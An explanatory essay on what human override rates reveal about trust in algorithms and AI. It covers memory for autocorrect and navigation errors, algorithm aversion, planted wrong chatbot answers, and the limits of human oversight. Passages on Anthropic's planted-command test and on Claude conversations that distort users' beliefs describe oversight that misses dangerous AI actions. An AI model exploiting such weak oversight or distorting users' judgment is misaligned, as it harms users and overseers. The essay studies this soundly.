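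The passengers predicted how bad a missed train would feel, not how often they would miss one. If the finding carries over to navigation, a driver who remembers an app sending them up a farm track may expect its next mistake to be just as bad. That would give them more reason to override a doubtful suggestion, even if they knew exactly how often the app was wrong. Researchers who ask people about "a time the app got it wrong" are therefore likely to hear about an unusually bad one, and could ask for several occasions instead.

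### Bad events and retold events

The evidence is mixed on whether people remember bad events better than good ones. Kensinger and Schacter studied fans' memories of the baseball game in which the Boston Red Sox beat the New York Yankees to win their 2004 playoff series. Fans of the two teams recalled similar numbers of personal details, but Yankees fans' memories were more consistent, and only Red Sox fans were overconfident in theirs.

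A larger study found that people remembered the good event better. *Effects of Event Valence on Long-Term Memory for Two Baseball Championship Games* (Breslin and Safer, 2011) reports a 2008 survey of 1,563 fans about two deciding games, one that the Yankees won in 2003 and one that they lost in 2004. Fans remembered the game their team had won more accurately and vividly. They had also gone over it more often, which Breslin and Safer think is why they remembered it better. In Pacific Standard's *An Unforgettable World Series?*, Safer points to the parades and championship hats that keep reminding fans of a win.

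People tell each other about autocorrect's mistakes but rarely mention the words it corrects properly. This retelling could keep the mistakes in memory longer, even if people don't generally remember bad events better than good ones.

### Successes that nobody notices

People don't notice many of the corrections that autocorrect gets right, so they don't remember them. When Alharbi and Stuerzlinger gave some students an autocorrect that never failed, one student couldn't tell whether it was on. Another wanted to go back and fix a mistake but found that the software had already fixed it.

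How people proofread may also help explain why they remember autocorrect's failures. In Lifehacker's *Stop Misusing Autocorrect*, Ken Kocienda, who led the team behind the first iPhone keyboard, recommends typing a whole message before checking it. This is efficient, but the writer then mostly sees the mistakes autocorrect made or missed, because the words it fixed look as if they had been typed correctly.

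Alharbi and Stuerzlinger asked all 20 students for stories about autocorrect, good or bad. In one, it changed the word "autocorrect" to "auto cucumber". In others, "dear" became "dead" in a message to a family group, and a student sent a curse word to his boss. One story had a happy ending, in which a friend got married after autocorrect mistakenly changed "have" to "love".

Some of these stories were about other people's phones. If someone tells ten friends about a failure, eleven people may remember it, but at most one person remembers an ordinary success.

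Most of the students still liked autocorrect. Eighteen of the 20 normally kept it on, 12 rated their phone's predictive features as good or very good, and only one rated them below acceptable. Two students whose autocorrect was set to fail 10% of the time described it as very similar to their own phone's. They are unlikely to have said this if their own seemed wrong half the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that people can tell stories about failures and still know that failures are unusual.

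Researchers could test this properly by logging people's autocorrections for a month, then asking them to recall examples and estimate the error rate. No such study appears to exist for autocorrect or navigation.

### "Death by GPS"

Navigation errors can become news. The heise online article *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"* describes a steady supply of amusing stories, such as one about a Briton who set out for Rome and ended up in a place in Germany called Rome.

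In *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues studied the more serious cases. They found no official database of such incidents, so they searched a news archive for English-language reports from 2010 onwards. After removing opinion columns and duplicates, they had 158 incidents, in which 52 people died.

| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 90 | 57% |
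| Stranded or stuck | 31 | 20% |
| Long detour, such as to the wrong town | 25 | 16% |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 | 4% |
| Trespassing | 5 | 3% |

In cases where the researchers could identify a technological cause, 53% involved missing or wrong information about a road, such as its surface or the height of a bridge. In cases where they could tell whether the driver was local, 78% of drivers were not. One driver who ended up in a swamp said she didn't know the area and had assumed the road was okay.

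These reports can't show how often navigation apps cause accidents. Lin and colleagues don't know what share of all incidents reached the news, and journalists may be more likely to report deaths than minor damage. A rate would also require the number of trips people took with navigation, which news reports don't provide.

The reports also can't be used to calculate how often people follow dangerous suggestions rather than catch them, because successful overrides are missing. A driver who sees that the suggested road leads into a lake and turns round doesn't make the news. The fatal incidents also include 21 in which distraction played a part, including one in which a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

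Earlier research found that inaccurate positioning and apps' failure to adapt to deliberate detours were major annoyances in everyday driving, but neither appeared among the 158 reported incidents. The reports are therefore more useful for identifying which faults can be dangerous than for judging how reliable navigation is.

### Losing confidence after seeing errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) opens with a driver who leaves their usual route because of traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug off this mistake. The researchers argue that if a GPS device had made it, many would be reluctant to use the device again in a similar situation.

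The driver is only an illustration. The five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, used forecasting tasks. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Before the main task, some made 15 practice forecasts, some saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, and some did both. All three groups saw the right answers as they went. A control group skipped this stage.

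Everyone then chose whether to be paid according to their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer earned $1. The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, but those who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than a human.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Faulty memory is unlikely to be the main reason, because participants had seen the results only minutes earlier. If people also forget an app's successes over the following months, the two effects could add up.

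Participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten students, which is more like deciding whether to use an app than whether to override one suggestion. Such aversion could lead people to stop using an app, but the effect may be weaker for software that lets them reject single suggestions. Dietvorst (2020) reports in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

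### When people prefer algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice that the answer was 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The researchers measured how far people moved:

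Weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, participants moved less than halfway toward the advice, 45% of the way when it came from the algorithm and 30% when it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 after advice from the algorithm and 149 after advice from people.

This result is compatible with algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups in the 2015 studies, who hadn't seen the model make mistakes, chose it more often than they chose a human. Other researchers have wrongly cited those studies as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general.

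| What people knew about the algorithm | What they decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hadn't seen it perform (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Whether to use its forecasts or a human's | More chose the algorithm |
| Had seen its forecasts and the right answers (Dietvorst and colleagues) | The same | Fewer chose it than in the control group |
| Hadn't seen it perform (Logg and colleagues) | How far to follow its advice | Followed it more than advice from people |

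People's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. Experienced forecasters relied on it less than the general public did, which made them less accurate. Drivers on familiar roads resemble these forecasters in some ways, since they are comparing the app with their own knowledge.

How people learn about an algorithm's performance may also matter. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed a study that seemed to show people always prefer human medical providers. They found that this was true only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When people knew the AI had performed better, they preferred it. Participants in the 2015 studies had also seen evidence that the algorithm was better, but they had watched it make individual mistakes. A summary may be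 easier to accept because it contains no particular failure to dwell on. Researchers could test this by giving some people the summary and others the individual results.

More recent work doesn't point to a general preference for humans or algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people were about equally divided between the two across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others didn't.

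In their 2026 study of the simulated kitchen, Lee and Sinchaisri found three main barriers to using an algorithm's tips: bad outcomes, tips that seemed counterintuitive, and tips that were hard to put into practice. Dropping a good tip after one poor round resembles aversion to an algorithm after it makes an error, but in this case the algorithm made no error.

### When it makes sense to dwell on errors

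Remembering rare errors can be sensible if the errors do serious harm. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue that people have time to consider only a few possible outcomes before they act. If outcomes came to mind only as often as they happen, someone would have to imagine almost 700,000 to have an even chance of considering a one-in-a-million disaster. It is more efficient for serious outcomes to come to mind more often than they occur.

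In a simple version of their model, the chance that an outcome comes to mind is proportional to its frequency multiplied by the size of its gain or loss. Suppose each right autocorrection saves one second and each wrong one costs 5.5 seconds, the average time to fix one in the copying study:

Right corrections: 980 × 1 = 980

Wrong corrections: 20 × 5.5 = 110

Errors would then make up about 10% of what comes to mind, well above their real share of 2% but far below 50%. For errors to reach half, the average one would have to waste 49 seconds. An ordinary typo wastes less than that, but one curse word sent to a boss could raise the average a lot.

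In the model, people also correct for how easily extreme outcomes come to mind by giving them less weight. In practice, people don't seem to correct enough. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and analysed the answers of the 78 who passed attention checks. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency (a rank correlation of 0.46). They overestimated murders about 160-fold but slightly underestimated headaches. Murders are also rarer and get more news coverage, which could explain part of the difference.

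A person can therefore have good reason to remember an error and still misjudge how often it happens. Someone who once sent their boss a curse word has a good reason to reread the next email. But if they conclude that autocorrect is usually wrong and turn it off, they lose 980 seconds of savings to avoid 110 seconds of repairs, at the values assumed here.

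## How to read trust from overrides

A careful user and a careless one can have the same override rate, and the rate can fall by two-thirds without any change in how people behave. People who say they trust AI more follow it more often, including when it is wrong. But people also follow wrong answers they would have given anyway, and many regularly use tools they say they distrust.

### The formula

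An override rate combines three numbers:

Override rate = w × catch rate + (1 − w) × false override rate

Here *w* is the share of suggestions that are wrong. The first term covers overrides of wrong suggestions, and the second covers overrides of right ones.

Suppose two people each receive 1,000 suggestions, of which 30 are wrong, and each person overrides 30.

| | First person | Second person |
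|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions overridden | 27 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Right suggestions overridden | 3 of 970 | 29 of 970 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 3% |
| False override rate | 0.3% | 3% |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |

The first person rejects almost every error and almost nothing else. The second does no better than someone who overrides 3% of suggestions at random. But the table doesn't show which of them trusts the system more. The first may trust it highly but check anyway because errors have serious consequences. The second may object to something the analyst doesn't count as an error, such as toll roads.

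The rate can also change while the person stays the same. Take someone who catches half of all wrong suggestions and overrides 1% of right ones:

If 10% of suggestions are wrong: 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 1% = 5.9%

If 2% are wrong: 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 2.0%

A company that improved its software this much could present the fall in overrides as growing trust, although the user treats right and wrong suggestions as before. The same fall could also have a worrying cause. If the software were still wrong 10% of the time but the user caught 11% of its errors instead of 50%, the override rate would also fall from 5.9% to 2.0%.

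An override rate can put an upper limit on the share of errors people catch. If they override fewer suggestions than are wrong, they must be missing some errors. For example, if 5% of suggestions are wrong and people override 2% of all suggestions, they catch at most 40% of the errors, and that many only if every suggestion they override is wrong.

Measuring the catch rate and the false override rate separately is more informative, but a fall in both doesn't prove that trust has grown. Both can also fall because overriding takes more effort, as happened when Beck and colleagues made people type in corrections.

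### Why researchers plant wrong suggestions

Suppose one programmer reads every command that an AI agent proposes and another reads none. If all the commands are sound, both programmers approve every one, even though the first agreed with each command and the second relied on the agent without checking. We can tell them apart by their overrides only when the agent suggests something wrong.

Errors that occur naturally are hard to use for measuring how often a person catches wrong suggestions. The analyst often doesn't know which suggestions were wrong. Many errors also occur in difficult cases, where the person had no better answer and so little chance to override. Errors may also be rare, and estimating one person's catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 wrong suggestions, or nearly 5,000 suggestions in total if 2% are wrong.

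Researchers who plant errors know which suggestions are wrong. They can place the errors at random and choose cases that people can handle alone. Anthropic's planted-command test did this with one prompt per tester, which gives a catch rate for the group but very little information about any one tester.

A researcher who plants errors in an algorithm's suggestions also needs a comparison group, or an answer from each person before they see the suggestion, because people sometimes make the same mistake on their own. Even then, a person who accepts a planted error may have trusted the system, been in a hurry or not checked the suggestion.

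### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) planted wrong answers in three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants solved seven short reasoning problems in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

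In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Those with access opened the chat on only slightly more than half of the problems.

| Condition | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
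| Chatbot available, with the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, with a wrong answer | 31.5% |

The chatbot's correct answers raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points, and its wrong answers lowered it by 14 (15 in the paper's abstract). People with the chatbot were also more confident overall (77%, compared with 65% without it), although about half of its answers were wrong.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per problem. The third paid some people 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after each problem whether they were right. This table covers only the problems on which people opened the chat.

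| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

News reports have given both 80% and 73% as the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The 80% comes from the first experiment. The 73% (73.2% in the paper) covers all the experiments, including those in which people worked under time pressure or received pay and feedback. Both figures leave out problems where people didn't open the chat. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on 52.8% of the problems where the chatbot had a wrong answer, so they followed the wrong answer on about 42% of all such problems.

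In the pooled data, people overrode the chatbot's wrong answers 26.8% of the time. This includes 19.7% of cases where they then got the problem right and 7.1% where they still got it wrong. An Ars Technica article, quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports that people accepted 73.2% of wrong answers and overruled 19.7%, which leaves out the unsuccessful overrides. Some of those overrides may have been timeouts, which Shaw and Nave counted as wrong answers.

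### How much of this was trust

When people follow a wrong answer from the AI, Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender", meaning that they adopt the answer with minimal scrutiny. But the wrong answers planted in the chatbot were mistakes that people tend to make on their own. In the bat-and-ball problem, someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents and got the same answer from the chatbot would count as having surrendered, even though the chatbot hadn't changed their answer.

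The group without a chatbot makes it possible to estimate how often this happened. In the first experiment, wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all problems. If they affected only people who opened the chat, the drop on those problems was:

14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 points

For every 100 wrong answers that people looked at, they followed about 80. On balance, only about 27 of those replaced a right answer, and people would probably have been wrong anyway in the other 53 cases. Losing 27 right answers in 100 is still a large effect, but it is about a third of what a reader might infer from the 80%.

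The third experiment shows why overrides of wrong answers and overrides of right answers should be counted separately. People who received pay and feedback overrode more wrong answers than people who didn't (42.3%, compared with 20.0%) and fewer right answers (7.8%, compared with 12.4%). A general loss of trust would have made them reject more of both. They also did better on a problem they had to solve without the chatbot (64% right, compared with 42%), so they were probably working harder and better able to tell when the chatbot was wrong. The experiment can't separate the effect of the pay from that of the feedback.

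This improvement can raise or lower the overall override rate, depending on how often the chatbot is wrong. The next table applies the formula to the rates from the third experiment.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Override rate, no pay or feedback | Override rate, pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 25% |
| 17% | 14% | 14% |
| 2% | 13% | 8% |

More discerning users override an unreliable chatbot more often than other users do, but they override a reliable one less often, because most overrides of a reliable chatbot are mistakes. This assumes that how often the chatbot is right doesn't change how people respond to its right answers or to its wrong ones, which is doubtful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested an AI that was almost always wrong, and notes that the effect it found might be weaker with one that is usually right.

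In Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short trust questionnaire had 4.4 times the odds of following a chatbot's wrong answer rather than overriding it and getting the problem right. But people filled in the questionnaire after the problems, so a good experience with the chatbot could have raised their scores. Ability and motivation mattered too. The odds were 63% lower for people who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test, and 54% lower for those who scored that much higher on enjoyment of effortful thinking. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that, of the traits it measured, a dislike of effortful thinking was most clearly related to being easily persuaded.

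A person may adopt an AI's answer for reasons other than trust. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* suggests that a ready answer may make it feel easier to commit, or that fluent wording may suppress the doubt that would normally make someone pause. Its experiments don't show which explanation is right.

### What the pattern of overrides adds

The distribution of overrides can be more informative than their number. Suppose a driver receives 1,000 instructions, 100 of them near home, and overrides 20. If 18 of those overrides are near home, the overall rate is 2%, but the rate is 18% near home and about 0.2% elsewhere. This driver probably trusts the app in general but knows the local streets better, as many of the Seoul drivers seemed to. The app might also have poor data for that neighbourhood, so an analyst should check whether its suggestions were worse there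 before concluding anything about the driver.

The reason for an override also matters, since only a third of the Atlanta drivers gave distrust as their main reason for leaving a route. To learn the reason, researchers have to ask, preferably within minutes of the override.

What a person does after an override helps show why they made it. If they reject one suggestion and accept the next, they probably objected only to the first. If they start rejecting correct suggestions that they used to accept, they have probably lost some confidence in the system. An analyst can measure this loss by comparing the false override rate before and after the system makes a visible error, then checking how long the rate takes to return to its earlier level.

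People who switch the system off after an error will be missing from that comparison, so the analyst should count them separately. Some people switch it off because they no longer need it, so it helps to check how many users who saw no error also switched it off that week.

Claude Code users' behaviour is a good test of whether overriding means distrust. More experienced users let the agent run without manual approval in more of their sessions, but they also interrupt it on more of their turns. If each override were a sign of distrust, these users would appear to trust the agent both more and less than newer users do.

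The two changes are easier to reconcile if users have started supervising in a different way. Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that the default settings require users to approve each action. Some users may therefore have wanted more automatic approval from the start and only changed the settings later. Others may have got tired of the prompts.

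People can also trust a system in one respect but not another. A programmer may let an agent run because they are confident it won't delete anything important, while still expecting to correct its approach several times a day.

Some people even seek out advice they are likely to reject. Park and colleagues gave each participant eight everyday dilemmas and three AI advisers tailored to the participant's answers on a values questionnaire. One adviser recommended the decision the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite decision.

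When participants chose which adviser to ask, they picked the third adviser 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. They may have wanted a good argument against their own inclination. A person who consults an adviser for that reason and then overrides it could still find it very useful. The preference weakened when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, including ones where the adviser would act for them. The researchers inferred from the questionnaire which decision each person would favour, so some participants may actually have agreed with the third adviser.

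### What people say and what they do

People's stated trust in an algorithm can differ from their behaviour, even in a simple experiment. So if overrides are a poor measure of trust, asking people directly may not be a better one.

In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025), 30 people used three music recommenders that were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Before each ten-second clip, the recommender predicted whether the listener would like it. Each person had rated the songs beforehand, so the researchers already knew whether the prediction was right. Listeners then rated the clip from 1 to 9, and after every ten clips they rated their trust in the recommender.

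Listeners' stated trust closely followed a recommender's accuracy, even within the first ten clips. But the predictions influenced their ratings whichever recommender made them. A prediction of dislike lowered the ratings of songs they liked by about 0.8 points, and a prediction of liking raised the ratings of songs they disliked by about 0.5. The main analysis found no sign that accuracy changed the size of these effects, so listeners could say they distrusted a recommender and still let it affect how much they enjoyed a song.

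A second analysis compared ratings of the same song across recommenders. Predictions of dislike lowered ratings about a quarter of a point more when they came from the most accurate recommender than when they came from the least accurate. Predictions of liking showed no such difference. Cheung and colleagues conclude that trust strengthens the influence of negative predictions. That may be right, but one positive result in a second analysis of 30 people is weak evidence.

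This kind of influence would never show up as an override or a failure to override, because listeners can't easily reject an expectation that has already changed how a song sounds to them, even though they can skip the song.

Some software developers also use AI tools they say they distrust. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 79% of respondents used AI tools at least occasionally, 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. Since 79% and 46% add up to 125%, at least about a quarter of respondents must have both used AI tools and distrusted their accuracy.

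A developer who tests everything an AI writes can sensibly use a tool that is often wrong, because it still saves time if testing the code is quicker than writing it. Testing also removes much of the uncertainty that makes trust necessary.

A year later, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reported that more than 87% of developers had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31%". Most of this increase could come from the wording. The 2025 survey asked how much developers trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". The 2026 survey offered these answers instead:

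| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

The 87% includes everyone except those who chose "don't trust it for most work tasks" and a small group who weren't sure or didn't use AI. A developer who chose "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could choose "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without having changed their mind. Trust may well have risen, since AI tools improved a lot over the year, but we can't tell by how much from these two questions. Our World in Data also warns that respondents are not a random sample, because frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey.

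According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. When developers work with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. They seem to avoid using AI where an error would be damaging or hard to spot. Override rates don't capture this choice, because a developer who never asks for a suggestion has nothing to override.

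Many people who use AI heavily also distrust it. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38% of people who used AI daily named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with it, compared with 47% of those who used it weekly. Daily users seem to trust AI slightly more, but that may be because people who trust it more choose to use it more often.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

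Researchers who want to know whether people rely on AI when they should usually look only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, use three common measures:

- The switch rate is the share of these disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.
- Over-reliance is the share in which the person switches when the AI is wrong. It equals one minus the catch rate for disagreements.
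- Under-reliance is the share in which the person doesn't switch when the AI is right. It equals the false override rate for disagreements.

They asked people to solve 30 problems in a row. For each one, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In one version, people with degrees answered science questions with two options. They got 67% right alone, and a simulated AI got 71% right. Its errors were random, so they had nothing to do with how hard people found a question. For every 1,000 questions, these figures imply:

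| | Person's first answer right | Person's first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 476 (agree) | 234 (disagree) |
| AI wrong | 194 (disagree) | 96 (agree) |

The AI is wrong on 29% of all questions but on 45% of those where the two disagree (194 of 428), so someone who keeps their own answer in nearly half of the disagreements is not necessarily too distrustful. For a third of the AI's errors (96 of 290), people give the same wrong answer before they see the AI's. Accepting those errors takes no trust in the AI, so the three measures rightly exclude them.

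In another version, professional doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms. When a suggested diagnosis was wrong and contradicted their own, they switched to it 26% of the time if they had reported high trust after the previous case, and 8% of the time if they had reported lower trust. When a suggested diagnosis was right and contradicted their own, they rejected it 68% of the time if they had reported low trust, and 40% of the time otherwise. Trust clearly predicts what doctors do, but even those who reported high trust usually rejected the wrong suggestions, and those who didn't report low trust still rejected many right ones.

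Across the versions, the correlation between trust and the switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. These figures are high partly because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust rating and compared the groups' average switch rates. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so the figures don't mean that an analyst could work out one person's trust from a few overrides.

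Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate each person's trust from what had happened so far, mainly how often the AI had been right. Their best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with stated trust in new sessions, so they explained only about a quarter of its variation. A method based on the person's own overrides might do better, but it would have to separate trust from everything else that affects overrides.

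One of their experiments, which used a real language model instead of a simulated AI, shows that people with similar stated trust can override at different rates depending on what they see on the screen. When people rated their trust at 9 or 10, they switched to 56% of the model's wrong answers that contradicted their own. In a second group, the model could also give people with this level of trust a reason why the other option might be right, and they switched to 42%.

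### How to judge a claim about trust

Suppose a company announces that users now override 2% of its software's suggestions, down from 6% last year, and concludes that they trust the software more. The company has measured reliance, and the steps below help to find out whether trust explains the change.

1. Find out how often the software was wrong in each year. A fall in the error rate from 10% to 2% could explain the whole change.
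2. Get the catch rate and the false override rate for both years. More trust should lower both, unless one was already near zero. If the software makes as many errors as before and users catch fewer of them, the announcement is bad news whatever the reason.
3. Find out what users would have done without the suggestions. If the software now predicts their choices better, they may agree with it more often without relying on it more.
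4. Check whether overriding became harder or riskier. An extra tap, a shorter time limit or a manager who asks for reasons could all lower the rate.
5. Count the people who left, switched the feature off or stopped using it for important work. Look for other ways to object as well, such as interrupting the software or rewriting its output later.
6. Compare what users said about trust in each year, but only if the company asked the same question of similar people. An answer about easily checked work says little about decisions that matter.
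7. Look for an experiment that changed only what people believed about the software. Logg and colleagues did this when they gave everyone the same advice and varied who it supposedly came from. If the company told half of its users that an independent test had found more errors than expected, and left the suggestions and the screen alone, a difference in overrides between the two halves would show that trust affects them. If there were no difference even though the users believed the news, the fall from 6% to 2% probably has another cause.

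## What rare overriding means for safeguards and design

When people rarely override a company's suggestions, the company may be influencing very few of their choices or a great many, depending on what they would have chosen anyway. People who can override an AI system often miss its errors, so they are a weaker safeguard than they seem. Several designs help people catch more errors, but most take extra time. The EU's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI don't apply until December 2027.

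### How many choices a suggestion changes

One way to measure a suggestion's influence is to compare the people who follow it with those who would have made the same choice without it:

Influence = share who follow − share who would have chosen the same anyway

Suppose 97% of people follow a suggestion and 90% would have chosen the same thing without it. The suggestion's influence is then 7 percentage points, or 7 million of every 100 million choices. The table compares this with two experiments described earlier.

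| Suggestion | Followed it | Would have chosen the same anyway | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 97% | 90% | 7 points |
| Tsuchiya and Baba's income predictions | 86% | about 70% | about 16 points |
| Banker and Khetani's inferior chargers | 49% | 9% | 40 points |

The shoppers overrode their suggestion most often, but it also changed the largest share of choices.

A company could have more influence by suggesting something fewer people want. In the assumed example, 10% of people would have chosen something else, and 70% of them went along with the suggestion. If the company instead suggested something only 10% of people want, and 70% of the others still went along, 73% of people would follow the suggestion and it would change 63 million choices. The real number would probably be lower, because the people who went along before may not have cared much either way. The override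 rate would also rise from 3% to 27%, although often only the company would see it.

### Shared errors

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that organizations using the same AI system share its faults. Suppose 1,000 clinics each treat one patient with the same unusual symptoms, and a clinic working alone makes the wrong decision 2% of the time. If the clinics err independently, about 20 patients get the wrong treatment.

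Now suppose all the clinics use one AI system, which is wrong about 2% of such sets of symptoms. Usually it is right and nobody gets the wrong treatment, but one time in 50 it is wrong for all 1,000 patients. If staff catch half of those errors, 500 patients get the wrong treatment. The average number of patients who get the wrong treatment falls from 20 to 10, but the worst case is much worse.

Shared errors are easier to discover, though. If each of the 1,000 clinics independently had a 1% chance of noticing the error, the chance that at least one would notice it would be over 99.9%. But the other clinics benefit only if someone collects these overrides and the supplier acts on them.

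### "A human can always override"

Human oversight stops only the dangerous actions that people catch. If an AI agent proposes 1,000 dangerous actions and people refuse 13.6% of them, the rate in Anthropic's planted-command test, 864 go ahead. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter of the economic research centre ZEW says too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

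Adding a person can even make decisions worse. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people working with an AI often did worse than the AI alone, reportedly because they followed it when their own judgment was better. Overreliance can't fully explain this, because someone who followed every suggestion would do exactly as well as the AI. People do worse only if they override some of its right suggestions. If an AI is right 90 times in 100, and a person corrects four of its errors but overrides eight of its right answers, they end up with 86 right.

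### Could small acts of deference add up?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to take over. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people's interests because they needed people to take part.
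2. AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in nearly every role, including making decisions.
3. Organizations come under pressure to use people less, and those that resist eventually lose out to those that don't.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to represent its citizens.
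5. People find this hard to stop through politics, because companies that gain from AI can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

They think this loss of control could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

Someone might ask an assistant which phone to buy, then how to answer a difficult email, then whether to take a job. Each good answer makes asking again more appealing. The person gets less practice at deciding alone and may become worse at noticing when advice doesn't suit them. Each request is reasonable, so nothing prompts them to stop, and anyone checking the override log would take their few overrides as a sign of satisfaction.

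Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which people who wrote with a language model produced less varied ideas, even after they stopped using it. But these results don't show that the participants lost control of anything important.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used AI to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

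In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of positive ratings than average. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that advice was good for them. These riskier conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of users giving feedback may have changed.

The study can't show whether small acts of deference add up, because it analysed conversations one at a time. If one person made a hundred sensible requests, each conversation would look harmless on its own. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

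### Three replies

People often gain by deferring. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied would have done better by following the algorithm. Sharma and colleagues argue that deference disempowers people only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. In their view, losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't disempower someone who has GPS.

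Ibrahim and colleagues agree that losing a narrow skill, such as mental arithmetic, may not matter much when the tool is reliable. They worry more about language models because these are less reliable than calculators and could weaken several connected skills, including reasoning, writing and judgment. As models improve, their unreliability becomes less of a concern, but the risk to these skills does not.

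Rare overrides can also be enough if people catch the most harmful errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong. Nineteen of these errors would waste one minute each, and the other would waste 1,000 minutes. Someone who overrides only the serious error prevents 98% of the lost time. The planted-command test is discouraging because most testers approved the one command that mattered most.

Finally, users can stop using an algorithm. Drivers in the Dutch study left their satnav off on 77% of trips, and a company that gives bad suggestions risks losing customers. But users have to notice that the suggestions are bad and have something better to switch to. Many of the Google users that researchers switched to Bing stayed there. A defendant can't choose which algorithm a court uses, and a company that gives up AI may lose business to competitors that keep it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument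 is therefore stronger for competing companies than for someone choosing a film.

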